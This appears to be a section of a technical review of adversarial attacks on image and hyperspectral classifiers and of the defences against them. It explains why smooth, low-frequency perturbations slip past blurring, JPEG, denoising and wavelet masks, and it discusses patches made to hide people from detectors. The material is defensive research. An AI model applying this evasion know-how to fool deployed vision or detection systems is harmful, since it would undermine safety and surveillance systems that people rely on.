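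The comparison is less certain because the reported numbers seem inconsistent with the attack's budget. For one bile-duct classifier, Gu and colleagues report 752 changed values and an ℓ2 length of 7.8. If no value changed by more than the budget of 0.01, the length could not exceed $0.01\sqrt{752}$, or about 0.27. Either the count refers to something larger than single values, the two measures use different scales, or the attack exceeded its budget. The published algorithm has no clipping step to enforce the budget.

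The brain results are also inconsistent. For one classifier, tumour accuracy was 21.9% under one attack and 4.7% under another, while accuracy on every other class was 100% under both. Given the share of tumour pixels implied by the first result, overall accuracy should have differed by about 0.7 percentage points, but the reported difference is 0.05.

### Changing the file or changing the scene

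All of these experiments changed numbers in stored images. The hyperspectral attacks may not work as published even when the attacker can edit a stored scene, because the patches they perturb overlap. With a 32 × 32 patch around every pixel, a single pixel can appear in up to 1,024 patches. Liu and colleagues perturb patches as separate examples and describe no step that makes overlapping ones agree, but an attacker who edits the scene file can give each pixel only one value per band. To reproduce the published results, the attacker would have to intercept the patches and alter them before they enter the classifier. Gu and colleagues' patches also overlap, and a pixel can appear in up to 121 of them.

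A physical attack would have to create the perturbation with materials, light or air. A surface with one coating could match the uniform regions of Shi and colleagues' attack, but the coating would also need the right brightness in every cluster of bands. The 3D attack would be harder to reproduce physically, since its perturbation can change sign between adjacent pixels and bands. The medical attack is realistic only in stored data, because nobody can recolor a patient's tissue to match the perturbation.

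Zhuang and colleagues tested FogFool only on digital images, although it looks like the most physical of these attacks. Its mask has a separate value for every pixel and colour channel, and each pixel in the UC Merced images covers about one foot of ground. An attacker with a smoke generator could at best produce the coarse part of the fog, and unoptimised fog had little effect on most of the networks.

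*Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (Lin, Young and Benediktsson, 2026) looks more closely at attacks in which the attacker does not control the camera. The attacker wants to hide objects from a passing aircraft but never sees the image it records, so they build a stand-in image from knowledge of the site and of common sensors. Because the aircraft's position is uncertain, the real image may be shifted by some pixels relative to the stand-in. Lin and colleagues treat this shift as random, with small shifts more likely than large ones, and choose the perturbation that works best on average. The attacks target anomaly detectors, which score how much each pixel stands out from its background, so the results do not carry over directly to classifiers.

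When alignment is uncertain, smooth perturbations have an advantage that does not depend on the classifier. If a sinusoidal perturbation repeats every $L$ pixels, shifting it one pixel along the direction in which it varies leaves a correlation of $\cos(2\pi/L)$ with the intended pattern. This correlation is $-1$ at $L=2$, where the shift inverts the perturbation, zero at $L=4$, and 0.93 at $L=17$. But an attacker cannot always use a smooth pattern. Lin and colleagues want to blend small, distinctive objects into their surroundings, and cancelling an object a few pixels wide requires a perturbation with equally fine detail.

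## Defences for image classifiers

A defender can process each image before the classifier receives it, or can train the classifier differently. Most input-processing defences remove fine detail, but a smooth perturbation works without it. Changes to training can protect against perturbations in any frequency band, but they work best against the kinds used in training.

### What a filter lets through

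A linear filter $F$ acts on the photograph and the perturbation separately:

$$F(x+\delta) = F(x) + F(\delta).$$

If a filter multiplies each wave in the photograph by a factor between 0 and 1, the defender must keep that factor close to 1 at low frequencies, because the classifier needs the coarse content which those frequencies carry. A low-frequency perturbation then passes through almost unchanged.

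A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave of length $L$ pixels by about $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$. The table compares a mild blur with one strong enough to halve the amplitude of a 17-pixel wave, the shortest an attacker can use at $r = 1/8$ on a 224-pixel image.

| Wave length | Strength left, σ = 1 | Strength left, σ = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 1% | 0% |
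| 4 pixels | 29% | 0% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 4% |
| 17 pixels | 93% | 50% |
| 75 pixels | over 99% | 96% |

The strong blur removes nearly all of the photograph's detail finer than eight pixels but only half of the 17-pixel wave. The attacker can also switch to longer waves, which the blur barely weakens.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* disputes that the early success of filters that remove high frequencies is evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, and the paper calls the filters' effectiveness on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet questionable. The experiments also lack a control, because removing the low frequencies for comparison would remove much of what identifies the object.

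### JPEG compression and reduced bit depth

JPEG takes the DCT of each 8 × 8 block, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are generally larger for higher frequencies. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, scaled to quality 75 in the usual way, the step is 8 for the block's average and 50 for its highest frequency.

Rounding can preserve one perturbation of a block and remove another of the same size, here a root-mean-square change of two brightness levels, or an ℓ2 length of 16. Brightening every pixel by 2 moves the coefficient for average brightness by 16, which is exactly two steps, so the change survives intact. A perturbation made of the finest wave moves the highest-frequency coefficient by 16, less than half of that coefficient's step, so rounding removes it if the photograph has almost nothing at that frequency. A wave with a wavelength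 of 17 pixels or more completes less than half a cycle within a block, so most of its energy falls in coefficients with small steps.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Using 3 bits gives eight levels, about 36 brightness steps apart. The rounding treats each pixel separately, regardless of frequency, but smooth perturbations may still survive it better than rapidly alternating ones. In a patch of sky whose brightness changes gradually, brightening every pixel by 8 steps moves about 22% of the pixels up a level and none down. A pattern alternating between +8 and −8 moves about 11% up and 11% down there, so the changes largely cancel when a convolution averages neighbouring pixels.

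In 2018, Guo and colleagues separately tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and reduction to 3-bit depth, using the boundary attack on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose photographs that the model still classified correctly after the transformation, so that the defence's own mistakes would not count as successful attacks. With 30,000 queries per attack, the pixel-noise version made no progress against either defence, while the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001, their limit for a successful attack. The attacker did not need to know which transformation the defender had used.

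The defences did slow the low-frequency attack. Without them, the median attack met the limit after 1,128 queries, whereas with them the average error took about 30,000 queries to reach it. A few difficult images can raise an average far above a median, so the slowdown for a typical image was probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Guo and colleagues do not report how much either transformation reduced accuracy on clean images, and the reduction does not show in their results because of the photographs they chose.

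Such defences can fail against other pixel-norm attacks, even though the pixel-noise attack, which has access only to labels, was unsuccessful. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested FACE, a 2023 defence that compresses low and high frequencies differently and then reconstructs the image. A ResNet-34 with this defence classified 93.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.0% under a 100-step version of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

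### Learned denoising

A denoiser estimates the original image from a noisy one, using what it has learned about natural photographs. In the simplest case, a DCT coefficient varies between photographs with variance $V$, and the noise adds variance $s^2$. The best linear estimate multiplies the coefficient's deviation from its average by

$$\frac{V}{V+s^2}.$$

The denoiser keeps 99% of the deviation if $V$ is 100 times the noise variance, but only 9% if $V$ is a tenth of the noise variance. Natural photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the denoiser passes a smooth perturbation as if it were part of the photograph. Neural denoisers are not linear, but they have the same weakness. The winning denoiser from the NeurIPS 2017 competition, for example, gave no protection against low-frequency perturbations computed on the classifier that receives its output.

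Diffusion purification, a newer defence, adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* notes that purification requires a lot of computation for each image and that adaptive attacks have exploited its reliance on randomness. It does not test purification against low-frequency attacks, so it does not show whether the added noise removes smooth perturbations better than older denoisers did. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, because adaptive attacks frequently break them.

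### Masking patches and textures

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, in which the attacker holds up a printed patch or wears patterned clothing to hide from software that detects people. The pattern covers a limited area, but its pixels can take almost any value. "Spectral" in the title refers to spatial frequency, not wavelength.

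Their defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), looks for unusually strong local contrast with the Haar wavelet transform. For a block of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, the transform computes one coarse value and three details:

$$A = \tfrac12(a+b+c+d), \quad D^h = \tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac12(a+d-b-c).$$

Each detail measures contrast within the block in a different direction. The defence then works as follows:

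1. Convert the image to grey and compute these values for every block. Repeat the calculation on the coarse values, up to three levels in all, so that the third level covers blocks eight pixels wide.
2. At each position, combine the three details into a single length, $\sqrt{(D^h)^2+(D^v)^2+(D^d)^2}$, and average it over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
3. Mark every region where this average exceeds 0.17 at the first level, 0.34 at the second or 0.68 at the third, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
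4. Blur the marked regions and run the detector.
5. Do this with zero, one, two and three levels and merge the detections, because a pattern's scale in the image depends on the person's distance from the camera.

The detector is adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table compares its average precision when used alone, behind a JPEG-based filter, and behind ASD. Average precision falls when the detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

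| Input processing | Clean | Cardboard patch | T-shirt patch | Tiled clothing texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| JPEG-based filter | 89.9% | 52.6% | 8.0% | 26.0% | 39.2% |
| ASD | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

ASD did not reduce precision on these clean images. On COCO, a larger and more varied collection, a stricter precision score fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. The JPEG-based filter lowered precision on clean images by six points and did not protect against any of the four attacks.

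The attacks in the table were adaptive. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of cardboard patch against ASD:

- They followed the gradient through the entire defended system.
- They added a penalty on the patch's wavelet details.
- They limited the patch's pixel values to a range of 0.17, which keeps its contrast below the thresholds.

The low-contrast patch worked best against ASD on an ordinary detector, reducing precision to 58.8%. With the adversarially trained detector, precision under that attack was 92.7%, and the wavelet penalty lowered precision the most, to 88.0%. ASD thus relies on adversarial training to stop patterns too faint for its mask.

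The mask offers almost no protection against the smooth, whole-image perturbations described earlier. Zhang and colleagues prove that changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes a level-$i$ detail by at most $2^i\varepsilon$. The thresholds are $2^{i-1} \times 0.17$, so a perturbation smaller than 0.085, or about 22 brightness levels, cannot by itself raise a detail to its threshold. Sharma and colleagues' untargeted attacks used only 16 levels. Very smooth waves can be much stronger and still escape the mask. For example, a wave 75 pixels long changes so gradually that it stays just below the thresholds even if it runs from black to white.

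Zhang and colleagues also tested the mask on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, using patches that covered 10% of the image and targeted one of five classes. The share of attacks that failed to produce the target class ranged from 16% to 76% across the five classes without the mask, and from 79% to 100% with it. This measure counts any label other than the target as a successful defence, even if that label is wrong.

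### Why adversarial training protects unevenly

Adversarial training chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to keep the loss low under the worst perturbation from a permitted set $S$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} J(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

In practice, the model trains on the perturbations that an attack such as PGD finds. In the linear model from earlier, if $S$ contains perturbations of ℓ2 length $\varepsilon$ within a band $B$, the worst one lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w_B\|$. Training can limit this drop by making $w_B$ smaller, but these perturbations do not penalize large weights at other frequencies.

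If $S$ covers all frequencies, the worst perturbation lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The derivative of $\|w\|$ with respect to the weights is $w/\|w\|$, so training applies the strongest shrinkage to the frequencies with the largest weights. In a deep network, one feature may respond to many frequencies, so protection can spread beyond the training band, to an extent that has to be measured.

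A defence's protection can be limited to attacks that resemble those used in its training. Zhang and colleagues' detector kept 93% to 94% precision under two attacks that make small changes to pixels, similar to those in its training, but only 9.6% under a T-shirt patch. The patch differs from the training perturbations in size and location as well as frequency, so this result does not isolate the effect of frequency.

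### Training on one band at a time

The band-limited training in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* changes only how the defender searches for perturbations. At each PGD step, the defender applies a frequency mask to the gradient before taking its sign. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet.

Besides testing the four broad bands described earlier, the team trained 64 models per dataset, each on perturbations at a single DCT frequency, and attacked every model at all 64 frequencies. On all three datasets, each model was robust at the frequency it was trained on, including low frequencies. This differs from an earlier finding that training with low-frequency noise did not reliably protect against such noise, but that experiment used random noise instead of adversarial perturbations.

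These low-frequency attacks were adaptive, because the attacker computed each perturbation on the defended model and chose its frequency. The defended models are still most vulnerable at frequencies far from the band they were trained on, especially if that band was low.

The results are weaker evidence about very smooth perturbations, because the lowest of the four bands is wide. It covers the first 16 frequencies, numbered as in an 8 × 8 JPEG block, and these include waves only about three pixels long. The sign function also adds some high frequencies to every perturbation, so training on the low band included some fine detail.

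The drop in clean accuracy depends on the dataset and on how the defender weights the frequency bands. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, the drop was generally larger when the defender gave more weight to low frequencies.

### Constraining the frequencies a model uses

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) changes the training loss without using adversarial examples. For each training image $x$, the defender makes a low-pass copy $x^{\mathrm{low}}$ and a high-pass copy $x^{\mathrm{high}}$, then penalises differences between the model's raw class scores $f$:

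$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_1\big\|f(x)-f(x^{\mathrm{low}})\big\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\big\|f(x)-f(x^{\mathrm{high}})\big\|_2^2 .$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty. With $\lambda_2$ set to zero, the model should produce the same scores with or without fine detail.

This penalty does not directly protect against smooth perturbations, because if $\delta$ passes through the low-pass filter unchanged, it appears in both the image and its filtered copy. The classifier's scores for the two can then change together, giving the wrong class without increasing the penalty.

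The team tested the models with white-box PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Models with the low-frequency constraint reached 41% accuracy under attack on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, but showed no robustness on CIFAR-10. Images in both datasets are 32 pixels wide, so image size cannot explain the difference. The useful information in SVHN lies mostly at low frequencies, while in CIFAR-10 it is spread across the frequency range.

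That does not fully explain the SVHN result. An ordinary SVHN model was already insensitive to the highest-frequency waves and sensitive to low-frequency ones, so one might not expect reducing its use of fine detail to help much. The 41% figure is for PGD, and the team followed published guidelines for detecting models that only appear robust because their gradients mislead the attacker.

On CIFAR-10, low-pass training seems to have moved the weakness to low frequencies. A model trained only on low-pass images became less sensitive to high-frequency waves, but adversarial perturbations computed on it were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for an ordinary model were spread fairly evenly. The team found that constraints covering several frequency ranges could improve robustness on datasets with information at many frequencies.

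The loss in clean accuracy probably also depends on the data. As the team trained models on increasingly blurred images, accuracy fell much more slowly on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. That test removed the fine detail entirely, so it only roughly indicates how much the penalty lowers accuracy. The PGD perturbations could include low frequencies, so the failure on CIFAR-10 already covers them.

### Separate processing for different attacks

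Xie and colleagues try to protect one model against both ordinary pixel-norm attacks and attacks that alter colours across the whole image. They argue that these goals conflict. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $u$ a direction that separates the classes, and suppose the model needs $g \cdot u \ge C$ to tell them apart. The shortest gradient that satisfies this has length $C/\|u\|$. If the model must also ignore every perturbation in a subspace $V$, such as small colour changes, $g$ must be perpendicular to $V$. Under the ℓ2 norm, its minimum length rises to

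$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u,V)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s_u}}\cdot\frac{C}{\|u\|},$$

where $s_u$ is the share of $u$'s squared length that lies in $V$. A longer gradient makes the model more vulnerable to unrestricted perturbations.

Xie and colleagues note that the argument applies to any threat that forms a subspace, including a low-frequency band. If 40% of the useful signal's energy lay in that band, complete insensitivity to it would require a gradient at least 29% longer. At 90%, the gradient would have to be more than three times as long. A defender need not aim for complete insensitivity, but the calculation shows why low-frequency robustness can require a much longer gradient when the coarse content identifies the class.

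Their defence, Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling (TaFD), gives different kinds of attack separate parameters:

1. For each training image, make one adversarial example with each of seven attacks, two with pixel norms and five that change colour or lightness.
2. Measure how each example's energy is divided between low, middle and high spatial frequencies, in brightness and in colour. Keep a running average for each attack.
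3. Group attacks with similar averages into six groups, updating the grouping every 50 training steps and matching the new groups to the old ones.
4. Train a small classifier to recognise the group from the image alone.
5. In selected layers, take the Fourier transform of the network's features and multiply it by smooth, learned masks, one for each group. Send the result to a set of convolution filters, called an expert, reserved for that group. An ordinary convolution runs alongside.

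The defender knows which attack produced each image during training, but at test time the small classifier must predict it. With seven attacks and six groups, nearly every attack has its own expert.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. The ACE attack applies a colour filter. Mean-AT averages the losses from all the attacks, TRADES balances clean and robust accuracy, and RAMP was designed for several pixel norms at once.

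| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-AT | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| TRADES | 77.2% | 6.6% | 18.0% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD had the best average here and in four of the other five combinations of dataset and network. In those five cases it led the best rival by 5.5 to 11.3 points, so the roughly 11-point gain in the paper's abstract is the best case. On Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-34 it came third, although the paper's text puts it second. Its clean accuracy was close to the best rivals', but the comparison does not include an ordinarily trained network, so it does not show how much clean accuracy the defence loses overall.

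Most of the benefit seems to come from separating the attacks rather than from the frequency masks. Removing the masks but keeping the separate experts lowered the average from 31.9% to 29.4%, while removing the grouping, so that every image followed the same path, lowered it to 26.0%.

Xie and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that tried to mislead the small classifier and the main network at once. For the ℓ∞ attack, the small classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero, but the main network's accuracy was no lower than under the standard attack. Pursuing both goals can weaken a perturbation, so this result is limited evidence that the routing is secure. An attacker could instead target each expert in turn and keep the most successful result, but the paper does not report this test.

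None of the seven attacks was restricted to low spatial frequencies. The colour attacks produce mostly low-frequency changes, but these follow the colours in the photograph and have no small ℓ∞ limit. A smooth ℓ∞ perturbation might therefore reach an expert trained only on colour changes. All the images, including those from Tiny ImageNet, were 32 pixels wide. The results therefore don't show how TaFD would work on larger photographs, where low-frequency attacks have been more effective.

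### Diffusion models in adversarial training

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses a diffusion model during training but not at test time. The diffusion model can supply extra training images, and its internal features can guide what the classifier learns. For the second use, the defender adds a little noise to a clean training image and passes it through a frozen diffusion model to obtain features $h^{\mathrm{DR}}$. The classifier receives an adversarial version of the same image and produces features $h^{\mathrm{CLS}}$. Training then minimises

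$$L = L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(P(h^{\mathrm{CLS}}),\, h^{\mathrm{DR}}\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $P$ is a small trainable network that converts between the two kinds of features, and sim is cosine similarity. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.2.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16. AutoAttack had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

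| Training | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, AutoAttack | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.9% | 49.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| With diffusion features | 74.5% | 51.8% | 76.2% | 53.0% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.4% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| With both | 76.3% | 56.4% | 76.9% | 55.5% |

Both additions improved clean and robust accuracy, so neither had a cost in clean accuracy compared with standard adversarial training.

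On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations for an adversarially trained network contained less high-frequency energy than those for an ordinary network, as in earlier studies. Perturbations for a linear classifier trained on frozen diffusion features, without adversarial training, also contained less high-frequency energy than those for the ordinary network. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than the ordinary network but was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Smoother perturbations were therefore not enough to indicate strong robustness, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

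Training on noisy images alone did not produce the benefit. When the team replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the 63.4% achieved without any features to imitate. The replacement features also made the classifier more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

If attacks on robust models rely less on fine detail, a filter placed in front of such a model removes less of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The JPEG-based filter lowered their adversarially trained detector's precision by six points on clean images, and by about nine and ten points under the two attacks with small pixel changes. They did not measure the frequencies of those perturbations, and some of the loss must come from the filter removing detail that the detector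 needed.

AutoAttack can use any frequency, so the ImageNet results cover smooth perturbations within 4/255 to the extent that the attack finds them. They do not cover the 16/255 budget at which Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency transfer attacks most useful against defended models. Even at 4/255, AutoAttack made the best ConvNeXt-B misclassify about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly.

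## Defences for hyperspectral classifiers

Many defences for hyperspectral classifiers change the network's architecture so that it classifies each pixel using other pixels or all the wavelength bands together. Others clean the input first or use adversarial training. A defence may perform differently against perturbations that are smooth across the scene, along wavelength, or both.

### Context from other pixels and bands

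Xu, Du and Zhang introduced the self-attention context network (SACNet) in 2021. It gathers context from the whole scene and uses it to classify each pixel, so a perturbed pixel does not have to stand on its own. In its usual form, self-attention computes a weighted average over all pixels:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1 .$$

Here $v_j$ holds the features at pixel $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is their weight for pixel $i$. *Masked Spatial-Spectral Autoencoders Are Excellent Hyperspectral Defenders* (2022) found SACNet competitive on three scenes under every attack tested, though its accuracy was still clearly lower than on clean data.

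The formula suggests a weakness against smooth perturbations. If an attack adds an independent random error to the features at each of 100 equally weighted pixels, averaging reduces the typical error tenfold. If it changes the features at all 100 pixels in the same way, the average changes by the full amount. This calculation is an inference and assumes fixed weights, though a real attacker can alter them too.

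WFSS, a later network, applies attention across wavelengths as well as pixels. By the same reasoning, averaging over bands would cancel errors that alternate from band to band but not errors that many bands share.

Gu and colleagues tested both networks against their medical attack, which averages the gradient over neighbouring pixels and, in the example they plot, leaves the attacked spectrum fairly smooth. They also tested three other defences: RCCA, which learns which pixels belong to the same class; S³ANet, which combines attention over several spatial scales with attention over all bands; and AIAF, which searches for features that attacks leave unchanged. The table gives accuracy on tumour or cancer pixels under the medical attack and the uniform-block attack described earlier.

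| Network | Brain, uniform blocks | Brain, medical attack | Bile duct, uniform blocks | Bile duct, medical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACNet | 16.5% | 8.5% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| WFSS | 68.0% | 62.3% | 57.1% | 45.3% |
| RCCA | 79.1% | 68.6% | 56.4% | 44.7% |
| AIAF | 83.1% | 70.3% | 78.3% | 66.1% |
| S³ANet | 84.3% | 72.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |

SACNet did about as badly as networks with no defence, and Gu and colleagues group it with the ordinary classifiers. They used patches 11 pixels wide, so SACNet's "global" context covered at most 121 pixels, which may have removed most of its advantage. The other four networks stayed far more accurate, but the medical attack was more effective than the uniform blocks against all of them.

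Another of their experiments bears more directly on spatial smoothness. Widening the averaging window from 3 to 11 pixels strengthened the attack, reducing accuracy on tumour pixels from 31.6% to 10.9%. At 15 pixels, the width of the patch, accuracy rose to 18.9%. The target was probably SACNet, because its 8.46% in the main results matches the full attack's score in a companion test.

The evidence is weak, however. A wider window also changes the size of the perturbation, which the published algorithm does not limit. Some of the results for the defended networks are also inconsistent. Under the medical attack, WFSS classified 98.9% of normal and 45.3% of cancerous bile-duct pixels correctly. The average of these is 72.1%, but the reported average is 66.6%.

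### Separating the perturbation from the features

Shi, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Defense via Perturbation-Disentanglement in Hyperspectral Image Classification*, process the input before an ordinary classifier receives it. Their method, PD-Defense, assumes that a small perturbation leaves many features of the image intact. Training has four steps:

1. Attack each training patch in two ways, for example with FGSM and PGD.
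2. Pass both versions through one shared encoder, which should extract the features $f_c$ that survive an attack. Two further encoders, one per attack, extract features $f_s$ that describe the perturbation.
3. Penalise statistical dependence between $f_c$ and $f_s$, and penalise disagreement between the $f_c$ of the two versions.
4. Average the two sets of surviving features and train a decoder to rebuild the clean patch from them.

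The measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(f_c,f_s) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(R K_c R K_s).$$

$K_c$ and $K_s$ contain the pairwise similarities of the $n$ examples under $f_c$ and $f_s$, and $R$ subtracts the averages. The value is high when examples with similar perturbation features also have similar surviving features. On the Pavia University scene, the weight on the disagreement penalty was zero, so one of the two mechanisms for separating the features was switched off.

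Shi and colleagues wanted PD-Defense to resist attacks it had not been trained on. They trained it on each pair of three attacks, one of which was the Carlini-Wagner attack, and tested it on all three. The table compares its accuracy against an attack when that attack was in the training pair and when it was left out.

| Attack | Pavia, in training | Pavia, left out | Houston, in training | Houston, left out |
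|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83–94% | 56% | 72–73% | 43% |
| PGD | 90% | 84% | 68–74% | 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 90% | 67% | 61–62% | 52% |

Leaving FGSM, the simplest attack, out of training weakened protection the most. Protection therefore depended heavily on which attacks were used in training, so there is reason to expect it to be weaker against smooth perturbations if training includes none.

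Plain adversarial training on FGSM and PGD examples did slightly better than PD-Defense against the unseen Carlini-Wagner attack, scoring 68.5% versus 66.6% on Pavia and 52.5% versus 52.2% on Houston. On clean images, PD-Defense scored much higher on Pavia (96.2% versus 87.2%) but two points lower on Houston.

These experiments cannot show what happens along the wavelength axis, because Shi and colleagues first reduced every spectrum to three principal components. An attacker working with those components cannot vary the bands independently.

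### Sawtooth spectra

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, study adversarial training itself. (This is a different team from those led by a Zhang in earlier sections.) In the first version of the paper, they claim to be the first to apply adversarial training to hyperspectral images, but Shi and colleagues had already used it as a baseline on the Pavia scene. Their contribution is to explain what goes wrong when adversarial training is applied to these images.

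An adversarially trained network's errors were mostly misclassifications as "meadows" in the Pavia scene and as "untrained grapes" in Salinas, another hyperspectral scene. Zhang and colleagues saw no such concentration in two collections of ordinary overhead images. They attribute the concentration in the hyperspectral scenes to the attacked spectra, which lose their smoothness and fluctuate from band to band in a sawtooth pattern. In their view, these fluctuations distort or erase the spectral features that distinguish materials.

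The fluctuations come at least partly from the attack. PGD's signed steps can move neighbouring bands in opposite directions by the full budget, here 8/255. On data scaled from 0 to 1, this creates a difference of about 0.06 between two bands whose clean values may be almost equal. An attack built from smooth curves would not produce the same fluctuations.

It is also uncertain whether jagged spectra cause the concentrated errors. The adversarially trained network classified only 76.8% of clean bare-soil pixels correctly, so if jaggedness causes those errors, it must do so through training. Uneven class sizes are another possible cause, since meadows and untrained grapes are the largest classes in their scenes.

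### Augmentation and its results

Zhang and colleagues propose AT-RA, which combines adversarial training with RandAugment, an existing method that applies randomly chosen changes to each training image. They removed three of RandAugment's 14 operations as unsuitable for hyperspectral data. The rest include shifts, shears, rotation, and changes in brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. The network then trains on adversarial versions of the altered images.

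AT-RA is meant to show the network more varied spectra and strengthen the connections it learns between neighbouring bands, without breaking up the scene. Zhang and colleagues first tried four other augmentation methods, including Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, and MixUp, which blends two images. They attribute the poor results to a loss of spatial smoothness. "Restoring" smoothness therefore means choosing training images that keep neighbouring pixels consistent. AT-RA does not filter the image at test time.

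The first version's headline figures come from a ResNet-18 on the Pavia scene with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 97.09% | 75.33% | 72.85% |
| AT-RA | 99.77% | 94.11% | 94.19% |
| Gain in percentage points | 2.68 | 18.78 | 21.34 |

Accuracy on bare soil under attack rose from 65.6% to 97.4%. Training took about eight times as long.

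The latest version drops the main gains from its abstract and claims only "competitive performance" against the best existing methods. It also applies AT-RA to six hyperspectral networks, including SACNet, on four scenes. The table shows their accuracy under 50-step PGD, averaged over the four scenes.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AT-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DilatedFCN | 50.5% | 60.7% | 72.5% |
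| SSFCN | 27.3% | 36.3% | 49.0% |
| SpaFCN | 49.2% | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| SACNet | 72.6% | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| RCCA | 50.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% |
| S³ANet | 78.1% | 85.6% | 92.2% |

AT-RA improved on adversarial training in all 24 combinations of network and scene, by 12.5 points on average. The gains ranged from 2.5 points for SACNet on Salinas to 36.6 for RCCA on Washington DC. The headline gain on Pavia was atypical, though not the largest. Clean accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations and never fell by more than 0.7 points.

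The augmentation helps, but these results don't show that it does so by repairing spectra. When Zhang and colleagues used one operation at a time, only rotation, which moves pixels but barely changes their spectra, improved robustness, and the improvement was slight. Robustness rose as they added more kinds of operation, but that could be because the variety kept the network from overfitting a small set of labelled pixels.

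The latest version adds a second method, AT-HARL, which changes the training loss instead of the images. It weights errors by the differences between class spectra and gives rare classes extra weight. Under the same attack, it averaged 92.8% on S³ANet, slightly above AT-RA, but reached only 69.5% on RCCA. The S³ANet result suggests that changing how the loss treats classes can achieve much of the benefit without more varied spectra.

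### Smooth perturbations against AT-RA

Zhang and colleagues' main results use pixel-norm attacks, none of them restricted to perturbations that are smooth in space or along wavelength. Gu and colleagues' attack comes closest to testing such perturbations, but they did not run it on AT-RA or isolate smoothness along wavelength. These studies therefore do not show how AT-RA handles either kind of smooth perturbation, and its likely behaviour has to be inferred from how it works.

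A defence that only smoothed each spectrum would be easy to evade, because slow variations across bands survive smoothing. Liu and colleagues tried averaging over seven bands, which restored little accuracy. This averaging leaves 75% of a perturbation that repeats every 17 bands and 97% of one that repeats every 50.

AT-RA is less exposed because it trains the classifier instead of filtering the spectrum. In a linear model with a weight $w_b$ for each band, the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_b|w_b|$. Shifting all the bands together lowers it by at most

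$$\varepsilon\,\Big|\sum_b w_b\Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_b|w_b| .$$

Training that limits the damage from the worst perturbation within the budget also limits the damage from any smooth perturbation within it, including this one.

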